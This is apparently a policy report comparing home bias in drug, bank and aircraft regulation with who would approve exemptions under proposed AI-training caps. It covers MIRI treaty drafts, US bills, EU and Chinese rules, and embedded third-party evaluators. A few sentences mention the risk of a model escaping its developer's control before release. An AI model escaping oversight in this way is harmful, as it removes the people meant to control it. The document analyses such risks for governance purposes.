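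*Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson 1997) examines FDA reviews between 1990 and 1992. Companies that spent more of their resources on research and had fewer other lines of business got faster reviews. Olson argues that reviewers treat these characteristics as signs of a good application, which makes them less worried about approving a dangerous drug. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Olson also found faster approvals for foreign companies and suggested that their drugs might be better.

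The two studies agree, but they are not independent, because the later one includes all the years covered by the earlier one. Olson also included only approved drugs. To test whether the higher quality of foreign drugs masked a bias toward domestic firms, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as how many drugs later proved unsafe.

### Rare-disease drugs in Europe

*Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite of the American result for European approvals. Orphan drugs treat rare diseases, and the United States and the EU encourage companies to develop them, partly by protecting them from competition for several years. The paper examines 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted between 2011 and 2023. By the end of 2023, the EMA had authorized the same drug for the same disease in 543 of those cases, or 67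 percent.

European companies did better than American ones. The EMA had authorized about 74 percent of their drugs, compared with 63 percent for American companies. Ding and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds are the share of drugs with an authorization divided by the share without one:

European companies: 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85

American companies: 0.63 / 0.37 = 1.70

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.7, or 1.69 with the exact data. European companies' drugs were about 17 percent more likely to have an authorization, not 69 percent more likely, since 74 is 17 percent more than 63.

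The study's abstract gives 1.69 as the ratio for European orphan approvals, but the detailed results show that it covers any European authorization, with or without orphan status. When Ding and colleagues counted only orphan authorizations, European companies had one for 31 percent of their drugs and American companies for 27 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difference in overall authorizations is statistically clear, and a reader might take it for home bias at the EMA. But the EMA rarely turned anyone down. Ding and colleagues traced what had happened to the 271 approvals without a European counterpart:

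| What happened in Europe | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The EMA refused the application | 9 |
| The company withdrew its application | 11 |
| The drug left the market after authorization | 17 |
| Suspension after authorization | 2 |
| The EMA authorized the drug in 2024 or by September 2025 | 30 |
| The company apparently never applied | 202 |

The researchers had no list of companies that stayed away, so they inferred the last figure, 202, by eliminating the other possibilities.

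Even on the worst assumption, refusals cannot explain the gap. American companies had 461 of the FDA approvals, and 172 of these lacked a European authorization. Suppose that all nine refusals went to American companies and that all nine were unfair. Without them, the share of American drugs lacking authorization would have been

(172 − 9) / 461 = 35%

instead of 37 percent, and the European companies' share was 26 percent. If we also assume that the EMA unfairly drove American companies to withdraw all 11 abandoned applications, the American share falls to 33 percent. More than half of the gap would remain.

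Company size probably explains some of the difference between American and European companies. Small companies were much less likely than large ones to have a European authorization, and the sample included 109 small American companies but only 38 small European ones. Small American companies accounted for 103 of the 172 American approvals without a European counterpart. In their main analysis, Ding and colleagues examined size and location separately, so the ratio of 1.69 includes any effect of size. They think many companies stayed out of Europe for commercial reasons, because European prices are lower and each country decides for itself whether to pay for a drug.

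The sample also favors European companies because it contains only drugs that the FDA approved. Every European drug in it had therefore been approved abroad, while many of the American drugs had been approved only at home. Suppose American and European companies each develop 100 good drugs and submit all of them at home, and 60 from each side are promising enough to submit abroad as well. If both agencies approve every application, the sample will contain 100 American drugs, 60 of them also approved by the EMA, and 60 European drugs, all approved by the EMA. European companies would appear to have a 40-percentage-point advantage at the EMA, although neither agency favored anyone.

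A comparison that started from a list of European approvals would probably tilt the other way. Ding and colleagues cite a study which found that the FDA and the EMA each issued more approvals to companies from their own region, as we would expect if companies apply at home first. To detect home bias, researchers would have to compare decisions on submitted applications, but these drugs received only nine refusals, too few for much of a comparison.

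### Japan, Malaysia and China

A study of Japan has the same limitation, but it separates the largest global companies from smaller foreign ones. Kasahara, Wakutsu and Nakamura (2025), in *Approval Disparities for New Drugs in the US and Japan*, found that 280 of the 633 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2022 still had no Japanese approval at the end of 2024. Compared with drugs from smaller foreign companies, the odds of lacking approval were about 58 percent lower for drugs from Japanese companies and about 56 percent lower for drugs from the largest global companies.

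Very large foreign companies did almost as well as domestic ones, which suggests that the Japanese agency was not mainly favoring domestic companies. More likely, both groups have the staff and money to apply in Japan, while many smaller foreign companies do not. The study records only whether a drug had approval, not whether the agency had refused it.

Malaysia has too few domestic applicants for a meaningful comparison of review times. *An Evaluation of Malaysian Regulatory Process for New Active Substances* (Mohd Sani, McAuslane and colleagues, 2020) covers the 26 products that Malaysia's agency approved in 2017, only six of them from local companies. Four of those six were biologics, which are drugs made from living cells or organisms, compared with eight of the 20 from multinationals. A difference in review times could therefore reflect the type of drug.

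Malaysia's rules include an explicit preference for domestic production. The agency can give priority to the first locally manufactured biosimilar, a close copy of an existing biologic, if the agency has not yet registered any biosimilar. Priority cuts the target review time from 245 working days to 120. The advantage is narrow because the first biosimilar from anywhere can also qualify. It applies to drugs made in Malaysia, whoever owns the company, and it speeds up the review without changing the safety standard.

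The largest difference between domestic and foreign drugs comes from China, but it is in insurance coverage, not approval. Zhu and Chen (2023), in *The reimbursement decision speed for oncology new drugs in China*, studied 186 cancer drug approvals by China's drug agency and measured how long public health insurance then took to cover the drugs. At any given time, a domestic drug still waiting for coverage was 3.7 times as likely to get it as a foreign one. Some foreign companies may not have wanted coverage at Chinese prices, but the ratio was still 3.2 among drugs whose makers had entered price negotiations.

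Zhu and Chen counted a drug as domestic if its first approval was in China rather than the United States, because Chinese companies sometimes hold the rights to foreign drugs. They offer two explanations for the difference. One is that Chinese companies accept lower prices, which is a good reason for an insurer to choose their drugs. The other is that the insurer has an official goal of encouraging innovation, especially in the domestic industry. Following that goal would be home bias if it led the insurer to prefer a Chinese drug over an equally good foreign one at the same price. Zhu and Chen did not compare the prices that companies offered, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

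## Who would approve exemptions under proposed limits on AI training

No international halt or cap on AI training is in force, so no international body decides on exemptions yet. There are only draft agreements, national bodies that test or regulate finished models, and bills in the US Congress that would create a stronger regulator. The draft agreements disagree about who should decide on exemptions, but the two most relevant ones do not leave the decision to the developer's own country.

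### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The book's website offers a sample treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters call it illustrative and say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

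The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). All member countries would meet in a conference, and a 15-seat Executive Council would oversee the agency's technical staff and their head, the Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect ten other countries to two-year terms.

*Article IV* lets developers train with less than 10²² FLOP without anyone's permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the country must report to the agency before training starts, supply the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The article bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

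The largest group of chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the lower threshold in

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

They would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs are less efficient, so both would take longer. The middle category therefore starts with projects that a well-funded university laboratory could manage.

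For that category, the article states that "Nonresponse by the ISIA after 30 days constitutes approval". The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes, though a country can appeal against excessive delays. The only ground the article lists for refusing a run is that the agency does not get enough access to the data. Once training has begun, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior.

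The treaty calls exemptions "carveouts". The agency could grant them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the Director-General considers them safe and two-thirds of the Executive Council agree. A carveout could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption that the agency will approve certain smaller runs.

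A two-thirds majority of the 15-member council is ten votes, so the five permanent members would need at least five others to grant an exemption. No country would have a veto, and the developer's government would have at most one vote. The draft is not quite consistent about the two-thirds requirement, because its article on the council requires only a simple majority for most decisions and does not list exemption votes among the exceptions.

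### A later draft gives the decision to the United States and China

The agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, keeps the same thresholds but changes who decides. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions.

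For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's country still reports to the technical body, but training cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data center, have approved it in writing. Under the draft, either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications". The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. They have no deadline, so if either does not respond, training cannot start.

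| Size of training run | Treaty published with the book | MIRI's later agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency approves, or stays silent for 30 days | An American and a Chinese inspector both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without an exemption, which needs two-thirds of a 15-member council | Illegal without an exemption from the technical body, which the US or China can veto |

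The later draft is stricter about ordinary training runs, but in one respect it makes exemptions easier. Under the book's treaty, ten countries have to vote for an exemption. Under the later draft, the technical body can exempt any activity that its Director-General deems safe, and the exemption stands unless the United States or China objects. Those two governments also have the power to appoint and recall the Director-General.

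The inspectors may provide a second check. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs their written approval, which, read literally, includes exempted runs above 10²⁴. On that reading, both countries would have to consent to an exempted run. The draft does not specify how this rule fits with the carveouts, so negotiators would have to settle that.

Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because the United States and China lead in AI and no agreement would work without both. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes. Other countries would be at a disadvantage. A French developer, for example, would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector, but France would have no vote unless it joined the council. The draft allows the council to add members but does not specify which countries.

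### What the drafts leave to national agencies

Neither draft lets a national regulator approve an exemption alone. The American inspector at an American data center comes closest, since they would be ruling on a domestic firm, but the Chinese inspector could still block the training run.

National agencies would still be involved from the start. Under both drafts, countries rather than firms report training runs, so a national office would presumably see each application first and could decline to forward it. MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement, from May 2026, adds that every member would have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions on AI research and document compliance with them.

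National agencies would have an even larger role before a full agreement existed. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips and research within their own borders, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. During the early stages, no international body could overrule a national one. If this process stalled partway, each country could be left deciding on exemptions for its own firms, though MIRI does not propose that as the final arrangement.

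Another proposal would rely on national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require developers who exceed a computation threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

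A network could start sooner than a new agency because some of the institutes already exist and employ people who know how to test models. It could still amount to national approval if each institute audited the developers in its own country, because the home institute would then have most of the influence. If staff from several countries audited every developer, the network would be more like the ECB's mixed supervisory teams.

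### What American authorities can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, is the most likely US body to approve exemptions. The government currently has little formal authority over training. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to have federal agencies assess national security risks. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

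The Commerce Department does have the power to restrict exports. In the same month, it told Anthropic, a leading American developer, that the company needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, the United States had never applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An export license resembles a training exemption because a national agency decides case by case whether a firm may do something otherwise forbidden. But the license controls who may receive a trained model, not whether a developer may train it.

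The White House has also relied on agreements with the companies. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that leading AI executives signed an accord on voluntary model safety measures with President Trump on September 29, 2026, after he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly.

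The White House gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It set the deadline through its Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

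Hashim and colleagues also write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This is hard to reconcile with the June order. The voluntary process may have become compulsory in practice, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to ignore its advice. Even so, this informal control applies to the release of models, and an American developer does not need a federal permit to train one.

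### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing and what the government could demand:

| | Who would test models | Main powers |
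| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit the pace of development |

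The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on July 23 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The newsletter Policy Gradients reported that this version would have let the government suspend a model's deployment and also its development, which includes training. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her version.

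Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would come closest to how the FDA handles drugs, because a company could not release a covered model until the regulator approved it. But a developer could finish training the model before then, so approval would come late for anyone worried that a model might be dangerous before its release, for example because it could escape from the company's computers.

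The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release.

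According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much of any input they use to build the models. Computation is one such input, so the clause could presumably support a domestic cap on training. CAISI would then have to decide how to treat a company that wanted to exceed its limit. Of the three proposals, this one would do the most to turn CAISI into a national approver. That would take time, because most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt dangerous models.

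Irwin (2026) reported in September, in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

States may also have a say in exemptions. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state AI laws, and Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that this made an otherwise strong proposal harmful on balance. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a federal exemption might not be enough for a developer in a strict state.

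### The European Commission and the Chinese authorities

The European Commission has firmer legal powers than any American agency, though its powers also mostly cover models that companies put on the market. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI drafts. The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

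One provision resembles an exemption procedure. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the developer avoids the additional duties. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to train the model. The act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so people could dispute how far the Commission can intervene in a training run.

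The European Commission acts for 27 countries, so it would not be a national approver. If the EU joined an international cap, its members would have to decide whether the Commission or their own governments would handle exemption applications.

China's main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other agencies in 2023. The measures require companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. They also set rules for training data, including that it must come from lawful sources. But they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not amount to a permit system for training.

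China's research ethics rules apply earlier. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must have an ethics committee review it. Outside experts must then review certain kinds again, including algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and some highly autonomous decision systems. The institution that wants to do the research is still responsible for the first review, and the criteria do not depend on the amount of computation.

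Other Chinese bodies could claim the approver's job. The science ministry led the work on the ethics measures, and the industry ministry oversees much of the technology sector. Scher and colleagues specify that one inspector must represent China, but not which agency would send that person.

### How evaluators depend on the developer

Whoever approves training will need information that only the developer has. The MIRI agreement gives the technical body access to all the training code and data, but it still relies on the applicant's side to estimate the computation. Inspectors could check that estimate by monitoring the chips. The model's abilities would be harder to check, because nobody can confidently predict them before training, as Scher and colleagues point out. An approver would have to judge a plan and could test the model only once training was under way.

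Outside evaluators already do some of this testing on finished models, on terms they negotiate with the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, roughly the access its own employees have. The company compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

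OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These arrangements give outsiders a much better view than testing a released product would, and the right to publish means that a company cannot simply hide a bad result. But the comparison with bank examiners holds only for access. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal power over the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. In September, Senator Schiff proposed changing this with a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress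 Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

A legal requirement would not by itself settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would have hired one or more verification organizations licensed by CAISI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator. They might also find it easier to recruit specialists. But a developer that can choose among licensed evaluators can avoid the one it expects to be strictest, much as a bank can avoid a stricter regulator by choosing a different charter.

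Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to a Politico report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator could still worry that a bad result would lose them the next contract. Boeing also paid the people who checked its designs for the FAA, though they were its own employees.

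Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policy that the company had openly advocated since June.

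Under the SAFE AI draft, the evaluators would be government staff, so developers would not choose them. These staff would still work inside the companies and would probably need the companies' engineers to explain how the models were built. The government would also have to recruit people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom already work for the developers.

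## What the record predicts about national approvers of AI training

Like aircraft, bank and drug regulators, a national approver of AI training would decide whether a firm could go ahead with something risky. The table compares the main cases. A "second check" means any other authority that might have corrected a regulator's mistake.

| Case | Who decided | Whose firm | Who bore the harm | Who held the information | Second check | Explanation the evidence favors |
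| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA, with Boeing employees doing much of the checking | Domestic | Passengers, mostly foreign | Boeing | Foreign authorities, which examined parts of the aircraft | Dependence on Boeing's information, with some capture |
| Irish banks before 2008 | Ireland's Financial Regulator | Domestic and foreign-owned | Mainly Irish taxpayers | The banks, though inspectors had found many problems | An IMF review in 2006 | Deference to banks and a shared belief in the boom |
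| 2011 capital exercise | National supervisors and governments | Domestic | Taxpayers, if a bank failed | Banks and national supervisors | The EBA, which left approval of the plans to national supervisors | Fear of a credit squeeze |
| Large German banks before 2014 | BaFin and the Bundesbank | Domestic | Taxpayers, if a bank failed | The banks, through their own models | None until the ECB took over | Favor toward large banks, for unclear reasons |
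| American state banks | State examiners | Domestic | Largely the national deposit insurer | The banks, though examiners read the loan files | A federal examiner every other time | Concern for the local economy |
| Mediator | France's medicines agency | Domestic | Mostly French patients | Servier, though the agency knew a good deal | A group of European experts | Capture in the broad sense |
| New drugs, 1979–2000 | FDA | Domestic and foreign | American patients | The companies | None built in | Familiarity with large companies |

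Firms held essential information in every case, but that does not fully explain the outcomes, because the Irish and French agencies had enough in their own files to act sooner than they did. More information would help a national approver only if its officials were willing to use it.

Review by a second authority made a difference when that authority could examine the evidence itself and make its own decision. The ECB could order banks to raise their risk estimates, and federal examiners read the loan files and gave their own grades. EASA in 2017 and the IMF in 2006 saw only part of the evidence, and neither warned of a problem. The European experts on Mediator saw a danger, but they asked Servier for a study and waited for it.

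The German and American bank studies deserve the most weight, because they include many banks that never got into trouble, while the inquiries into the MAX, the Irish banks and Mediator all followed disasters. Only the FDA studies compare how one regulator treated domestic and foreign firms, and they found no preference for domestic ones. The record therefore supports predictions about local leniency much better than predictions about home bias.

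### When most of the harm falls abroad

A simple model shows how an honest and well-informed national approver could still make decisions that are bad for the world. Suppose a developer asks its own government for a training exemption. The approver counts the benefit to its own country, B. It also considers the expected harm, H, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. But it counts only the share of that harm, s, that would fall at home. It approves if

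B > sH.

Suppose the domestic benefit is B = 10, the total harm is H = 40, and the share of harm that falls at home is s = 0.2. The approver counts only the harm at home, 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so it approves. If nobody abroad benefits, the world loses 40 − 10 = 30. If s were 0.8, the approver would count 0.8 × 40 = 32 and refuse. The decision changes at s = 10/40 = 0.25.

The same approver can also be too strict, because it ignores benefits abroad. Suppose a medical model would bring benefits of 10 at home and 50 abroad, and the expected harm is again 40, with 80 percent of it at home. The approver weighs a domestic benefit of 10 against a domestic harm of 32 and refuses, although the world would gain 20 overall.

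The approver may also misjudge H. Suppose s is 0.4, so the expected harm at home is 16 and the approver should refuse even if it considers only its own country. If the developer's tests make an accident look half as likely as it is, the approver estimates that harm at 8 and approves. Relying on the firm's information can thus lead to the same mistake as ignoring harm abroad.

American state examiners fit the model fairly well. When they close a bank too late, much of the cost falls on the national deposit insurer, while the jobs and loans that an early closure would endanger are local. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* reaches a similar result in a theoretical model, where national supervisors monitor international banks too little. But the Irish bank regulator and the French drug regulator were lenient even though Irish taxpayers and French patients bore most of the harm.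 Leniency can therefore have other causes, and an approver may be too generous even when s is close to 1.

### Prediction 1: leniency enters through classification and measurement

A lenient approver would probably accept favorable descriptions of projects, or favorable numbers, more often than it would grant open waivers. Boeing avoided scrutiny of MCAS partly by describing it as an addition to an existing system. The French drug agency did not classify Mediator as an appetite suppressant, so its restrictions on those drugs did not apply. Low risk estimates and smaller regulatory adjustments helped banks meet their capital requirements.

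An AI developer could similarly describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, or leave some of the computation out of the total. Suppose it uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate training data with an older model, and 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model on that data. The total, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is over the cap in the MIRI drafts. If the approver decides that generating the data was not training, the project is under the cap and does not need an exemption, so the decision would not appear in a later count of exemptions.

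Classification already matters in the United States. In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download, from its voluntary review of advanced AI (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption may be sensible if these models are less capable, but it gives developers whose models are near the boundary a reason to argue that they qualify.

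There is also evidence against this prediction, because regulators have often been openly lenient. The FAA gave Boeing an exception for its crew-alerting system and gave Gulfstream extra time to deal with fuel icing. Italy helped its banks by public decree, and Irish supervisors left a lending limit unenforced. An AI approver could legally grant exemptions, so it would have less need to disguise them. Whether it did so would probably depend on what other countries could see. If they could inspect every exemption but not every measurement, generous measurement would be the easier way to help a firm.

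### Prediction 2: leniency grows with discretion and economic strain

American state bank examiners were most lenient where grading relied heavily on judgment and where unemployment was high. In the 2011 capital exercise, banks relied more on doubtful capital where supervisors had stronger powers and where a credit squeeze seemed more likely. An AI approver with vague criteria might also be lenient if a refusal threatened a large employer or a region that depended on data centers.

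Ireland is the main counterexample to the claim that economic strain makes regulators lenient, because its supervisors were most lenient during a boom. Maddaloni and Scopelliti's results leave open the possibility that regulators' discretion to approve case by case makes firms more prudent.

Economic strain may also matter less for AI training than for banking. A bank short of capital may stop lending, but a developer that cannot train a larger model can keep selling the ones it has. Pressure on the approver would more likely come from investors who had paid for the next model, or from a government that feared losing its lead in AI.

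Fixed criteria would limit discretion, but good ones are hard to write. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and that the amount falls as algorithms and data improve. A strict numerical limit would need frequent revision, and whoever revised it would have discretion too.

### Prediction 3: large applicants gain the most

German bank supervisors, American state examiners and the FDA all seem to have favored large firms, though probably for different reasons. But the largest bank in each country relied somewhat less than others on smaller adjustments in the 2011 capital exercise, and it did not react more than others when the ECB took over supervision.

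Large American AI developers already have better access to the rules. On August 1, 2026, the White House completed its framework for reviewing powerful models before their release. It then showed the framework to selected companies, a group that generally did not include smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The White House had not done so by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

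A developer that knows how the government will test its model can prepare for the tests, but this advantage does not show that reviewers are more lenient with large companies. Under a training cap, nearly all applicants for large exemptions would be large companies, so any advantage would probably go to developers the approver already knew over newcomers.

### Prediction 4: approvers lean on the applicant's own tests

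Regulators in all three fields worked largely from tests that firms had designed, run or paid for. Boeing did not share a bad simulator result with regulators, and Servier took years to begin the kind of heart study that European experts wanted. Bank regulators relied on banks' own risk models, and Haselmann and colleagues cite research by Behn and others that found banks misreported the risk of loans to companies with a low probability of default.

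Several writers expect this problem to be worse in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can develop without corruption, through ordinary contact between officials and firms, especially in technical fields where risks are hard to measure. These arguments are plausible, but they also apply to an international agency because it would need the same experts.

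Others worry about the companies' influence on policy more generally. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, accept that industry has an important role in policymaking but warn that it can bend regulation toward private interests. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go further and describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. But *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns that companies can also complain of capture to defeat regulation they dislike. That is a good reason to ask for evidence like Carpenter and Moss's before accepting that anyone has captured an AI regulator.

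Regulators can reduce their dependence on firms. EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests of the MAX, and France's health insurer found the danger of Mediator in its own records. But EASA ran its tests only after two crashes, and the insurer's study came more than 30 years after the drug went on sale. An AI approver could not test a model before training began, so it would depend most on the developer when it decided whether to grant an exemption.

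### Prediction 5: strict review pushes activity elsewhere

After the ECB began supervising large German banks, smaller banks took on a larger share of risky loans. Haselmann and colleagues compare this with work by Irani and others on US corporate loans. When capital requirements rose, banks short of capital held fewer loans, and nonbank lenders filled the gap.

Altavilla and colleagues found no such replacement for companies that were behind on their payments, and few American state banks changed their charter to escape the rotation of examiners. Activity moves only if someone less closely supervised is willing and able to take it on.

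Small firms could not easily take over the largest AI training runs, which require thousands of specialized chips, but they might achieve similar results with less computation. Suppose, to use another invented number, that the computation needed to build an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run just below 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Developers would then have a reason to assign their best researchers to algorithms, unless the agreement also restricted that research, as the MIRI drafts do.

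Work could also move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped AI development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up with the current frontier within about two years. Any strict approver, national or international, would face this problem, but it would probably influence a national approver more because a developer could threaten to leave the country.

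### How AI differs from the earlier fields

An AI approver would have few applicants. A single refusal could set back one of the country's only leading developers, and officials would negotiate with the same people repeatedly, both of which would push the agency toward leniency. With so few cases, the agency could examine each one thoroughly, so a shortage of examiners might matter less. But leniency would be much harder to detect. The American study used about 45,000 bank examinations, while ten AI decisions a year would give researchers almost nothing to compare.

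Governments also want advanced AI for themselves, particularly for defense and intelligence. The nearest parallel in the earlier cases is the suspicion that European supervisors tolerated banks' large holdings of government bonds because their governments needed to borrow. A government's own demand for AI gives its regulator a strong reason to be lenient with projects the government wants, but it could make the regulator stricter with a company that quarrels with the government. Anthropic, for example, is in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

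The possibility of a catastrophe at home pushes toward strictness, though less than one might expect. Suppose an accident would harm people all over the world equally. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so s would be about 0.04. With a benefit of 10, all of it domestic, an American approver would refuse only if the expected harm exceeded

10 / 0.04 = 250.

Any expected harm above 10 would be too much for the world as a whole, but the approver would accept up to 25 times that. It would still refuse a project it considered likely to kill a large part of its own population. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. An official who believed that a single project accounted for even a small part of that risk would have a strong reason to refuse it, but one who dismissed such warnings would count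 little harm.

Rival states could push an approver in either direction. Without a reliable agreement, an approver may assume that a foreign developer will train a similar model anyway, so it counts only the harm that its own approval would add. Suppose B is 10, H is 40 and s is 0.4. The approver counts a harm of 16, which is more than B, and refuses. But if it thinks half of the harm would happen anyway, it counts only 8 and approves. If its rival reasons the same way, both go ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so an American approver could find this argument tempting.

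Under an agreement that both sides can verify, rivals would push each other toward strictness, because each could check the other's exemptions and threaten to leave the agreement if those exemptions were too generous. The MAX groundings suggest that foreign authorities can act before the domestic regulator does. But rivals may also object in order to hurt a competitor, and the dispute over Gulfstream and Bombardier shows how hard it is to tell safety concerns from bargaining. An approver that expected bad faith from a rival might ignore its justified warning.

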